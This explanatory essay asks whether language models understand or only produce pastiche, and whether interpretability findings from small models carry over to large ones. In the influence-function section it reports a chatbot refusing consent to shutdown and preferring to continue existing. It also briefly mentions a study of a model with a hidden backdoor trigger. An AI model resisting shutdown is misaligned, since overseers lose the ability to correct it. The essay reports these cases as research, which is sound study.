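# Understanding in small and large language models, and whether one can stand in for the other

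## What pastiche, understanding and scale mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces whole paragraphs by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people disagree about whether these models understand anything they write about or only recombine pieces of the text they were trained on. Much of the evidence comes from small models, which cost little to train and whose workings researchers can examine in detail, but the models most people use are far larger. The dispute therefore depends on what would count as understanding and on whether findings about small models hold for large ones.

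### Scale

A language model consists of a long series of additions and multiplications. The adjustable numbers in that series, called parameters, start out random. During training, a program takes a passage of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

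"Scale" covers the number of parameters in a model, the amount of text it is trained on, and the computation, or number of arithmetic operations, that training takes. Computation grows roughly as the product of the other two. A model with more parameters has usually been trained on more text as well, so a difference between it and a smaller model could come from either.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the field's growth and listed a dozen models as recent large language models. Here are four of them beside GPT-2, the OpenAI model that researchers have probably dissected more than any other.

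| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| GPT-2 (four sizes) | 2019 | 124 million, 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion | 40 GB |
| MegatronLM | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

(OpenAI first reported 117 million parameters for the smallest GPT-2, and both figures appear in the literature.) Parameter counts rose more than four-thousandfold from BERT to Switch-C, but Switch-C uses only a small part of its parameters on any one token, so the counts need careful interpretation.

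The threshold for calling a language model "large" has kept rising since. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and researchers now treat it as a small model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues described Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight model in Anthropic's range, as a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Eighteen months later, in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) drew on the same study and described their evidence as coming from "relatively small models". Anthropic has not published Haiku's parameter count. Most developers of frontier models don't publish theirs either; OpenAI stopped with GPT-4 in 2023. Exact comparisons of size therefore have to use models whose parameters anyone can download.

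### The pastiche explanation

In January 2023, five weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the sceptical psychologist Gary Marcus called the system beneath it "the king of pastiche" on The Ezra Klein Show's *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* (2023). According to the excerpts in MindBlog's *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (2023), he meant that, to a first approximation, the system cuts and pastes. It also uses templates. If A is followed by B in the training text, the system joins something that looks like A to something that looks like B. Marcus attributed both the clever poems and the blunders to this procedure, since nothing in it represents what connects A to B. He also doubted that size would help, because bigger models come closer to the sound of language without becoming more truthful.

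Bender and colleagues had made a related charge two years earlier. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a "stochastic parrot", where stochastic means governed by chance. They cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and found that the models' success had depended on those cues. They also argued that language pairs form with meaning and the training data contain only form, so a model has no access to meaning however much text it processes.

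Language models have changed since 2021. Next-token prediction is now one of several training stages, and The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that the parrot label described models that had gone through little else. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper with two others, published updates in 2026, which Salvaggio (2026) mentions in a line-by-line reading of the original passage.

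People mean different things by the phrase. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that go under the name. Some are about how models work, for instance that they are tables of word-sequence frequencies, or that their competence will collapse on unfamiliar material. Others are about standing, and hold that a model cannot answer for what it asserts and so takes no part in the practice of giving reasons. Experiments bear almost entirely on the claims about how models work. The essay counts Marcus's view among the falsifiable ones, which seems right, but the view is falsifiable only once we specify what the pieces of the pastiche are. There are two candidates for these pieces, and they need different evidence.

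On the strong version, a model's outputs reuse stretches of its training text, either word for word or with substitutions in a template. This is true of some outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) rejects pastiche as a general explanation, but cites several studies in which models reproduced training passages verbatim. Evidence against the strong version would be a run of correct outputs that have no source in the training text. There are about 10²⁴ pairs of twelve-digit numbers, far more than there are tokens in any training set, so a model that reliably added such pairs could not be looking up the sums. Nor would it save the strong version to say that the model looks up sums of single digits and joins them, because joining them correctly, with the carries, is the procedure for addition. Similarly, if the reused stretches of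 prose can be as short as a word or two, the strong version no longer distinguishes copying from ordinary writing, since every English sentence consists of words that somebody has used before. Anyone testing the strong version therefore has to fix the length of the stretches and the permitted substitutions beforehand.

On the weak version, outputs recombine known ideas and methods, whatever their wording. Evidence against it would be a result that depends on an idea or method that specialists cannot find in the earlier literature. This is much harder to establish, because specialists must judge what counts as a new idea and because almost all expert work recombines old ones. Klein asked Marcus whether people are not kings of pastiche too, and said that his own answer to a question about the Buddhist concept of emptiness would mostly average what he had read. A doctor who treats a patient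 well with textbook medicine has also recombined known methods, and may understand the case perfectly. So even if the weak version were true of every output, it would imply that a model's originality is limited but leave open whether the model understands.

Marcus answered Klein that a person has an internal model of something in the world and keeps updating it, while the pastiche machine has no such model. Bender and colleagues likewise deny that a language model's text rests on any model of the world. Researchers can check this claim by examining what the program contains.

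### Understanding as behaviour and as internal organisation

The older definition of understanding is based on behaviour. A model understands a subject if it answers correctly on new cases, including cases that differ in kind from its training data (out of distribution), and if its answers change when a relevant detail changes but not when an irrelevant one does. This definition is practical because it can be applied to a model whose internals nobody can inspect.

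Its weakness is that very different processes can produce the same answers. Beckmann and Queloz recall Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up each reply in an enormous table. No real model could hold a table for every conversation, so the realistic worry is that models use shortcuts. In an example Queloz and Beckmann describe, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to sort film reviews reliably into positive and negative. However, certain attention heads (components that move information from earlier words to the current position) were detecting actors' names, which happened to correlate with good or bad reviews in that collection. Replacing a name with one that had the opposite association often reversed the model's classification. Testing the model on new reviews from the same collection would not have exposed this, because the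 names would still have predicted the ratings.

Queloz and Beckmann treat this as a practical matter of trust. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. A model that scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark may still be relying on shortcuts, so the doctor would like to know how it has done on similar patients. But which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. The argument is good for unusual cases but weaker for ordinary ones, since medicine relies on plenty of drugs whose record is better known than their mechanism, and Queloz and Beckmann themselves accept behaviour on novel cases as a partial indicator.

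Their alternative defines understanding by internal organisation, which they build up from features, connections and circuits. At each point in the computation, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space of many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for a concept, and movement along it means more or less of some property. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz report that it responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This test shows that the feature affects the output rather than merely varying with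 the topic.

Connections are learned dependencies between features. For example, activity in the Michael Jordan feature increases activity in the basketball feature, which is how the model stores a fact about him. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a procedure, such as adding two numbers, and it can work on cases that did not appear in the model's training data.

Queloz and Beckmann call such structure "sound circuitry" if it mirrors the subject well enough to give correct answers when the model uses it. Their full definition requires independent grounds for reading the internal states as standing for particular things, so that researchers cannot simply choose labels that make the model look good. The states must also affect the output. The relations among them must approximately match the relations in the subject that matter for the task, the match must not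 be accidental, and the computation must use it. Soundness is a matter of degree and is always relative to a task and a range of cases.

Under Queloz and Beckmann's definition, a model understands its task in a particular case if sound circuitry for that task produces the answer. The model must have the circuitry, the case must activate it, and the circuitry must be applied correctly and control the answer. Several partial mechanisms may fill this role together, and the model may use different ones in different cases.

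The definition distinguishes the depth of an understanding from its hold, which a test score does not separate. An understanding is deeper when its circuitry is more accurate and more general. Its hold is how reliably that circuitry becomes active and determines what the model writes. A model that gets 70% of a set of problems right may contain a crude rule that works for 70% of them and that it always applies, or an excellent rule that governs its answer only 70% of the time. Queloz and Beckmann would give the first model more basic training, while the second may need only later training that brings out the rule it already has. Sound circuitry can fail to show in behaviour for several reasons, so a wrong answer does not prove that the circuitry is missing.

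This definition won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Bender and colleagues that language has meaning only where somebody intends to communicate, because no discovery about circuits could supply that intention. It does address what Marcus asked for, an internal model of the world, because it specifies what finding one would involve.

### A diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked which other symptom the doctor should ask about if limited to one. The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, and its second most likely was protein in the urine. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that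 involves high blood pressure, but both answers are signs of it.

A model could get to this answer in two ways. On the direct route, words such as "pregnant", "headache" and "blood pressure" raise the probability of "visual disturbances" because they often occur near it in medical writing. This is roughly the process Marcus described, and it doesn't use a representation of any disease. On the indirect route, the symptoms activate a representation of preeclampsia, which then activates the disease's other symptoms.

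To tell the routes apart, the team drew an attribution graph, a map of which features activated which others between this prompt and this answer. Most of the model's individual neurons respond to many unrelated things, so they are little use for such a map. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce much of Haiku's computation using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time and many have a recognisable meaning. The contributions of these features add up, so the researchers could calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activation of each later one. The graph shows features as points and these effects as lines. The researchers then removed the weak lines and grouped features of similar meaning by hand.

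In the graph, the lines from the symptoms to "visual disturbances" pass through a cluster of preeclampsia features. If Haiku had taken only the direct route, they would have run straight from one to the other. Pregnancy contributes most to that cluster, followed by blood pressure, and the other symptoms contribute much less. The preeclampsia features feed features for visual problems and for protein in the urine. A rival cluster for gallbladder and bile duct disorders is active at the same time.

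But the graph describes the substitute network, which copies Haiku imperfectly, so the team also suppressed the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. This should have made little difference if the direct route had produced the answer. Instead, the features for the disease's other symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the second diagnosis, gallbladder disease. Lindsey and colleagues had chosen their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of any suppression, so they are less likely to have fitted their explanation to the result.

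For this prompt, the strong version of the pastiche explanation is wrong about the process, because something inside the model connects A with B and the answer depends on it. The weak version is still consistent with the result, because every link in the chain is textbook medicine, and Haiku could have learned each one from text that states it explicitly.

That example is also a single prompt, with textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. They found many rules of thumb alongside the orderly steps, some medically sounder than others. In another case, a 45-year-old man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposes asking about chest pain. This is an excellent question because it helps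 to distinguish heart failure from an acute blockage of the heart's arteries. Features for both conditions were active, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to those for the blockage, and the team could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the two diagnoses against each other.

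## How people argue from a small model to a large one

The preeclampsia experiment used one prompt and one model. To draw a conclusion from it about a larger model, people need a premise about how the two models compare. Arguments from a smaller model to a larger one take four forms.

| Argument | Starting point | Conclusion | Premise it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A small model does the task | Models of this kind can do it | The success is genuine, and the large model is of the same kind | The large model could do it this way but learns or uses something else |
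| General denial | A small model fails at the task | Models of this kind cannot do it | All such models share the cause of the failure | The cause was the small model's size, its training or the test |
| Trend | Performance changes steadily over several sizes | It will reach a certain level at a larger size | The curve keeps its shape, and nothing but size changes | The curve bends, or an ability appears only above some size |
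| Shared mechanism | Researchers find a mechanism inside a small model | The large model works the same way | Training leads models of different sizes to the same solution | The large model has room for a different solution, or for several |

People easily confuse "a small model can do this" with "the large model does this". Inferring the second from the first also requires the premise that the two models share mechanisms.

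### What one success or one failure shows

Queloz and Beckmann rely on the argument from existence. They treat findings from small models as "possibility proofs" about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The findings show that a transformer can form features that track a subject, connect them suitably and build procedures that work beyond memorised examples, since one clear case is enough to prove this possible. They add that if smaller models can do this, larger ones ought to be able to as well. A large network could hold a working copy of a small one and leave its other parameters unused. But training has to produce such a solution, and a pessimist would point out that a larger model has more room to memorise and so less need for one.

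Queloz and Beckmann give three reasons why larger models should generalise at least as well as smaller ones. First, training reduces a model's error by small steps, and it can get stuck at parameter settings where every small step increases the error. Extra parameters provide more directions in which a step might reduce it. Second, larger models are more likely to land on simple solutions. Some parameter settings fit the training text only if nearly every value is exactly right, while others, which correspond to simpler rules, tolerate small changes. If the tolerant region is twice as wide as the exact one in every direction, it is about a thousand times as big with ten parameters and a million times as big with twenty, so its share of the possible settings grows with the model. Third, a larger model has spare capacity for rare tasks, which a smaller one learns less well because frequent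 tasks compete for the same parameters.

These reasons describe tendencies. Queloz and Beckmann warn that a model better equipped to form general procedures may still not form them, activate them in the right cases or rely on them. If a famous textbook case appeared hundreds of times in its training data, a frontier model might answer it from memory, even if it could also reach the answer by first identifying the disease, the route Lindsey and colleagues traced in Haiku.

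The claim that language models in general lack an ability is harder to support, because a model can fail at a task for which it has sound circuitry. Less reliable mechanisms may outweigh that circuitry, or the model may have to answer before it has done enough computation. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Rai and colleagues (2025) on models that failed to balance parentheses. When the researchers amplified the more reliable mechanisms the models already had, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. It would have been wrong to conclude from the original scores that even the tested models could not balance parentheses, let alone language models in general.

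A claim that a large model can't do something is safer if it follows from the model's design. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute when it must answer in a single pass, and training cannot remove them. But a model can get around these limits by writing out intermediate steps.

### The proposal for "analog" models

The argument from shared mechanism also underlies a policy proposal. In *Position* (October 2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues proposed that any laboratory releasing a frontier model be required to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters, a similar design and the same training data, and the laboratory would then train it to imitate the large model (distillation). Outside researchers would develop safety measures on the analog, and the laboratory could apply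 them to the original. Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. That estimate looks low for a model trained on all the same data.

The proposal assumes that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, and that abilities grow smoothly with size. For the first assumption, Upadhyay and colleagues cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the hypothesis that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data or whether they process text or images. This would support the proposal less than it seems to, because if models become alike as they become capable, a model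 with 1% of the parameters has converged least.

To test the hypothesis, researchers have to compare models whose internal lists of numbers differ in length. They give both models the same inputs and check whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs, while local measures check only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identified two distortions in such scores. Similarity that arises by chance depends on the length of the lists, and reporting the best match among all pairs of layers gives deeper models more chances to score well. The paper corrected for both by measuring how similar the models look when inputs are paired at random and counting only similarity beyond that.

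After the correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. The overlap in nearest neighbours remained, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that it still rose clearly with size, although the distances to those neighbours did not converge in the same way. Larger models are therefore increasingly alike in which things they represent as similar, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements converge.

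*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compares small and large models from the same family, which is closer to the comparison the proposal needs. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, and many models reuse those lists at the end to turn the result back into a token. Within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the lists were arranged similarly across model sizes. Gemma 2 was an exception, and in the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate lists for input and output, only the output lists matched. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the arrangement as almost identical from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and omit these exceptions.

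Lee and colleagues then fitted a linear map between the output lists of two models and used it to transfer steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They took vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, from Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and applied them to the 8-billion one. In most cases the effects resembled those of the larger model's own vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that maps fitted to the models' internal activity successfully transferred vectors into a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite Narmeen Oozeer, who co-wrote the proposal and studied models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. In that work, a vector from a model with half a billion parameters reduced the trigger's success from nearly 100% to under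 5% in models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion.

None of these experiments covers the size gap in the proposal, where the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) has since tested a gap of that size, between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 (the larger uses about 22 billion parameters on any one token). Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and often stops to recheck its work. Vitenko found a direction in the small model's activity that makes it carry on instead of rechecking. He fitted linear maps from the small model's activity to that of three larger ones and added the mapped direction at their paragraph breaks. On 400 mathematics questions, this shortened the output by 30% to 35% at all four sizes. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the maps alone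 do not explain the effect.

A direction found in a small model can control a model more than a hundred times larger, but tools built to read the small model work less well on larger ones. Vitenko trained one program to describe the small model's activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. On ordinary text, the two programs recovered 63% of the variation in the small model's activity, but only 33% to 39% in the 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions. The descriptions also contained little about how the larger model's next step would differ from the small one's, so they missed most of what was specific to the larger model.

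A smooth rise in test scores implies nothing about how a model will respond to an intervention, so the assumption of smooth growth gives little support to Upadhyay and colleagues' inference that measures tested on an analog will affect the original predictably. Vitenko had to tune the strength of the added direction separately for each model. Relative to the model's existing activity, the strength was 1 for the smallest model, 0.75 for the next two and 1.5 for the largest. Nobody could have extrapolated the last value from the first three. On hard competition problems, the intervention reduced accuracy by 7.0, 3.2, 5.4 and 5.6 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest.

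Fitting the maps also requires access to both models' internal activity. Outside researchers could find a promising direction in an analog, but only the laboratory could transfer it or check that it worked. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that behaviour unique to frontier models may not appear in analogs and call for more research on transfer.

### Whether very small models are different systems

An opposing view holds that very small models are different systems from large ones, not reduced copies of them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives some evidence for this from five models in Pythia, an open model family. Steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts in the smallest model (160 million parameters) and for 9 in the largest (6.9 billion). The paper also tests a measure meant to predict where steering works. Its correlation with the actual effect was 0.42 in the smallest model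 and 0.86 in the largest, so a team with only the smallest model might have discarded a good measure.

Depth may be part of the reason. Models often receive a word in several pieces and have to join them internally. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) argues that smaller models are worse at this because they have fewer layers to do it in and fewer parameters to share among languages. In tests on four languages with little training text, a method that depends on this joining mostly worked better in larger versions of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters, although the 4-billion version was an exception.

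Other findings hold across a wide range of model sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured how much features overlap between sentences that share a script, a language or a meaning. A shared script produced more overlap than a shared language, and a shared meaning produced far more than would be expected by chance. The pattern was the same in Gemma 3 models of 1 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

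Whether a small model is a reduced copy of a large one therefore depends on the property being studied and on how small the model is. In Pythia, the number of steerable concepts levelled off between 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. If that holds in other models, analogs would be large enough for this kind of work, since the analog of a trillion-parameter model would have between 5 billion and 50 billion parameters. GPT-2 is a more doubtful stand-in, because even its largest version has only 1.5 billion. The term "the same circuit" also needs care, because Sean Trott has distinguished several ways in which circuits in two models can correspond.

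### Scaling as de-noising

People who think that small models resemble large ones still have to explain what size adds. The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost (2021), argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that size mostly "de-noises" abilities already evident in small models. On this view, most of the advance came with the smallest of the new models, such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Larger models show the same strengths more reliably and write for longer before they say something absurd, but they have no fundamentally new ones.

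In one example, nost examined a report by OpenAI researchers that models with about 100 million parameters name George Washington as every president, while models with 3 billion get the order right. nost gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at how they ranked possible names for each next president. The smaller models often had the right name in their top ten. In another example, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, though GPT-3 is 500 times larger. BERT-Large had trained on examples of each task, whereas GPT-3 was only given some in its prompt, so nost concluded that prompting is a poor way to find out what greater size adds.

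The thesis is hard to test because it does not specify how often a model must succeed before an ability counts as present. Another blogger, janus, showed why this matters in a reply to nost's post. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰, which is about 1 in 38,000 if *p* is 0.9, 37% if it is 0.99 and 90% if it is 0.999. Removing noise from the steps can therefore let a model usually complete a task it almost never completed before, which for most purposes is a new ability. nost objected that ordinary writing also takes many steps but improves gradually, though he thought the argument might explain why GPT-3's arithmetic had appeared so abruptly.

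When the post came out in November 2021, nost no longer fully endorsed all of it. An added note mentions preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, including two tasks on which performance improved smoothly and two on which it jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The research mathematics of 2026 has refuted nost's forecast that larger models would be useful but banal, and relatively weak at abstract reasoning, of which "little will come".

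### Differences in training, reasoning time and tools

But this does not show that size made the difference. The smallest model in Vitenko's experiment has 1.7 billion parameters, only slightly more than the largest GPT-2, and it solves half of a set of 128 problems from mathematics competitions. No GPT-2 model could do anything like this. After GPT-2, developers changed the training text and added later training aimed at reasoning. They also let the model write at length, an average of 5,602 tokens per question on an easier set of 500 problems.

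The main confound in comparing the small models that researchers dissect with the large ones that people use is that they differ in more than size. The small ones are often base models, trained only to predict text, and researchers often test them on a single next token. Deployed frontier models have had further training, can reason at length before answering and can use tools such as search engines. A difference in behaviour could come from any of these or from size. Tools can also hide the mechanism, since a model that passes a sum to a calculator gives the right answer whatever circuits it has for addition.

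In one case, researchers have estimated how much later training contributes when model size is fixed. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model's written reasoning consists of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and that the corresponding activity already occurs in its base model. They trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and nudged the base model's activity toward that move, which closed most of the gap between the two models. The base model could already make the moves but did not reliably make them at the right time. This resembles de-noising, except that later training removes the noise and the number of parameters stays the same.

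The time a model spends reasoning also complicates trends. In December 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, dismissed reports that scaling was "hitting a wall", arguing that scaling now included the computation a model uses after training (quoted in Willison 2024). The newsletter AI Snake Oil had published a prediction that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. Nobody has tested that prediction, because developers changed their training methods while scaling.

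Comparing models of different ages adds another difficulty. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that newer model families need much less computation to reach a given test score. This might be because of better designs or because training data increasingly resemble the tests. Researchers can avoid the problem by training proxy models, which follow the large model's recipe with far less computation. But they also have to run the experiment on larger models. König and colleagues stress that experiments on proxies cannot by themselves establish that a result extends to the larger size, and that proxies below the size at which an ability emerges cannot be used to study it at all.

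## Tracing outputs to training text in small and large models

The strong version of the pastiche explanation holds that a language model works by reusing stretches of its training text. If so, each output should depend mainly on the passages that contain those stretches. Researchers have checked this in models of up to 52 billion parameters by estimating how much each training passage contributed to an output. The passages that matter most differ greatly between small and large models.

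### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a given output would change if a model's developers added one passage to its training text. The direct way to measure this is to train the model again with the passage included, which is impractical for millions of passages. Frank Hampel introduced a mathematical shortcut into statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network it had been used on before had 300 million.

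The formula multiplies three quantities:

influence of passage *z* = ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ × (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ × (−∇*L*(*z*, θ))

θ stands for the model's final parameters, and the formula is easiest to read from the right. *L* measures how badly the model predicts the passage. Its negative gradient, −∇*L*, has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which a training step on the passage would move the parameters.

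Moving the parameters would also increase the model's errors on the rest of the training text, steeply in some directions and gently in others. The curvature matrix *G* measures this steepness, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in the steep directions. The term λ*I* adds a little curvature in every direction so that the inverse stays finite.

*f* is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the output, given its prompt. The prompt and output together are called the query. The query gradient ∇*f* measures how fast *f* changes as each parameter changes, so multiplying it by the change in the parameters gives the change in *f*.

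Suppose a model has only two parameters and a passage pushes each up by 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the first moves by 0.1 and the second by 2. If *f* rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 0.2 per unit of the second, the influence is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Without the curvature matrix, the influence would be 3.2, nearly all of it from the first parameter, which the other training text holds in place. An influence of 1 means one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the output by about 2.7.

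*G* is difficult to work with because it has a row and a column for every parameter, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the model's layers as independent, so that each has its own smaller matrix, and approximates each layer's matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller ones. One describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 10¹⁶ entries with two matrices of 10⁸ entries each. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the directions implied by the two small matrices but remeasures the curvature along each direction.

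Computing a gradient for every training passage would still take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query gradients so that dozens fit in memory, and compared each passage with all of them at once. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each.

### From shared strings to shared themes

The team studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of the outputs came from an early Anthropic chatbot built on an even larger model. For those outputs, the scores show which passages would make each of the four models more likely to produce the chatbot's text.

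In the shutdown query, a user tells the chatbot that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The chatbot refuses and writes that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all share short strings with the query but have little or nothing to do with its subject. One describes Anglican churches in colonial America that "had grown accustomed to existing under their own authority". Another is about an Israeli government that has "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage is a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew cannot stay. The second is about a man dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake. Both are about facing an end, though the desert scene is so loosely related to the query that few people would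 have predicted its influence.

The trade query asks the chatbot to imagine that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, which could take turns yielding to each other. The chatbot rejects the trade because it "encourages a race to the bottom". The top training passage for the smallest model is a comment about parody that happens to contain the words "a race to the bottom". For the largest model, it is an article on designing AI agents' objectives so that the agents do no damage while exploring.

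Here are the trade query and five others, with the influence of one passage for each model. Three of the passages for the larger model ranked second to fourth, and the rest ranked first.

| Output | Passage, 810 million parameters | Score | Passage, 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of the trade | Comment on parody | 0.681 | Article on AI agents' objectives | 0.126 |
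| Joke about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister, which mentions the band Nickelback | Note on Nickelback's Grammy nomination | 2.570 | Satire on Brexit | 0.096 |
| Sum about hair clips sold | Lawsuit over clips on an elevator cable | 0.411 | Worked example on averages | 0.081 |
| Search program with disguised variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | The same kind of search in another programming language | 0.015 |
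| Plan for making paperclips | The word "paper", repeated | 0.910 | Article on self-aware machines | 0.075 |
| Inflation is measured with the Consumer Price Index | Economics notes that name the index | 0.122 | Economics notes that name the index | 0.055 |

For simple facts, the two models depend on similar text, as the last row shows. In every row, the larger model also depends less on the passage shown. One more copy of the Nickelback note would make the small model about 13 times as likely to produce the Bieber joke, while one more copy of the Brexit satire would make the large model about 10% more likely to produce it. This may be partly because the small model gave the joke a very low probability to begin with, which left more room for an increase.

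Most of the published examples come from the smallest and largest models, but a translation test covers all four sizes. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a query about what water is made of, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence rose gradually through the two middle sizes and was greatest at 52 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the larger models respond to meaning, since a Korean answer shares hardly any strings with an English passage.

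Grosse and colleagues usually set aside passages whose influence came from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such passages were errors of the method or real effects. Excluding them may have made the larger models look better than they should, since the strong pastiche explanation predicts that some passages will matter only for a few shared tokens. But the researchers applied the same rule to the smallest model, and passages with matching strings still ranked highest there.

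### How widely influence is spread

If an answer came from one or two stored passages, those passages should account for most of the influence on it. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That influence is concentrated, but 1% of the several million passages scanned is still tens of thousands. In the 52-billion-parameter model, none of the eight plotted queries had a passage with an influence score above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. An answer several sentences long needs a far higher total score to become probable, so it must draw on many passages.

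A wide spread does not rule out copying, however. Grosse and colleagues tested the method on six famous texts, including the Gettysburg Address and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. At every model size, the 100 most influential passages for each text all contained nearly the same words as the text itself, so the method can detect memorised text. Yet the top score for the *Anna Karenina* sentence was only 0.009, lower than any in the table above, presumably because so many people have quoted it that one more copy adds almost nothing. A low score can therefore mean either that a model generalised from many different passages or that it memorised many identical ones, and the only way to tell is to read the passages.

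Grosse and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot's ordinary answers were copied from its training text. For each answer, they examined the training passages that shared the most distinctive words with it, since any copies would be there. They found no clear case of an answer copying a sentence or following a paragraph's sequence of ideas, but they could not rule out subtler kinds of memorisation.

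### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual questions with mathematical ones. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million training passages by influence.

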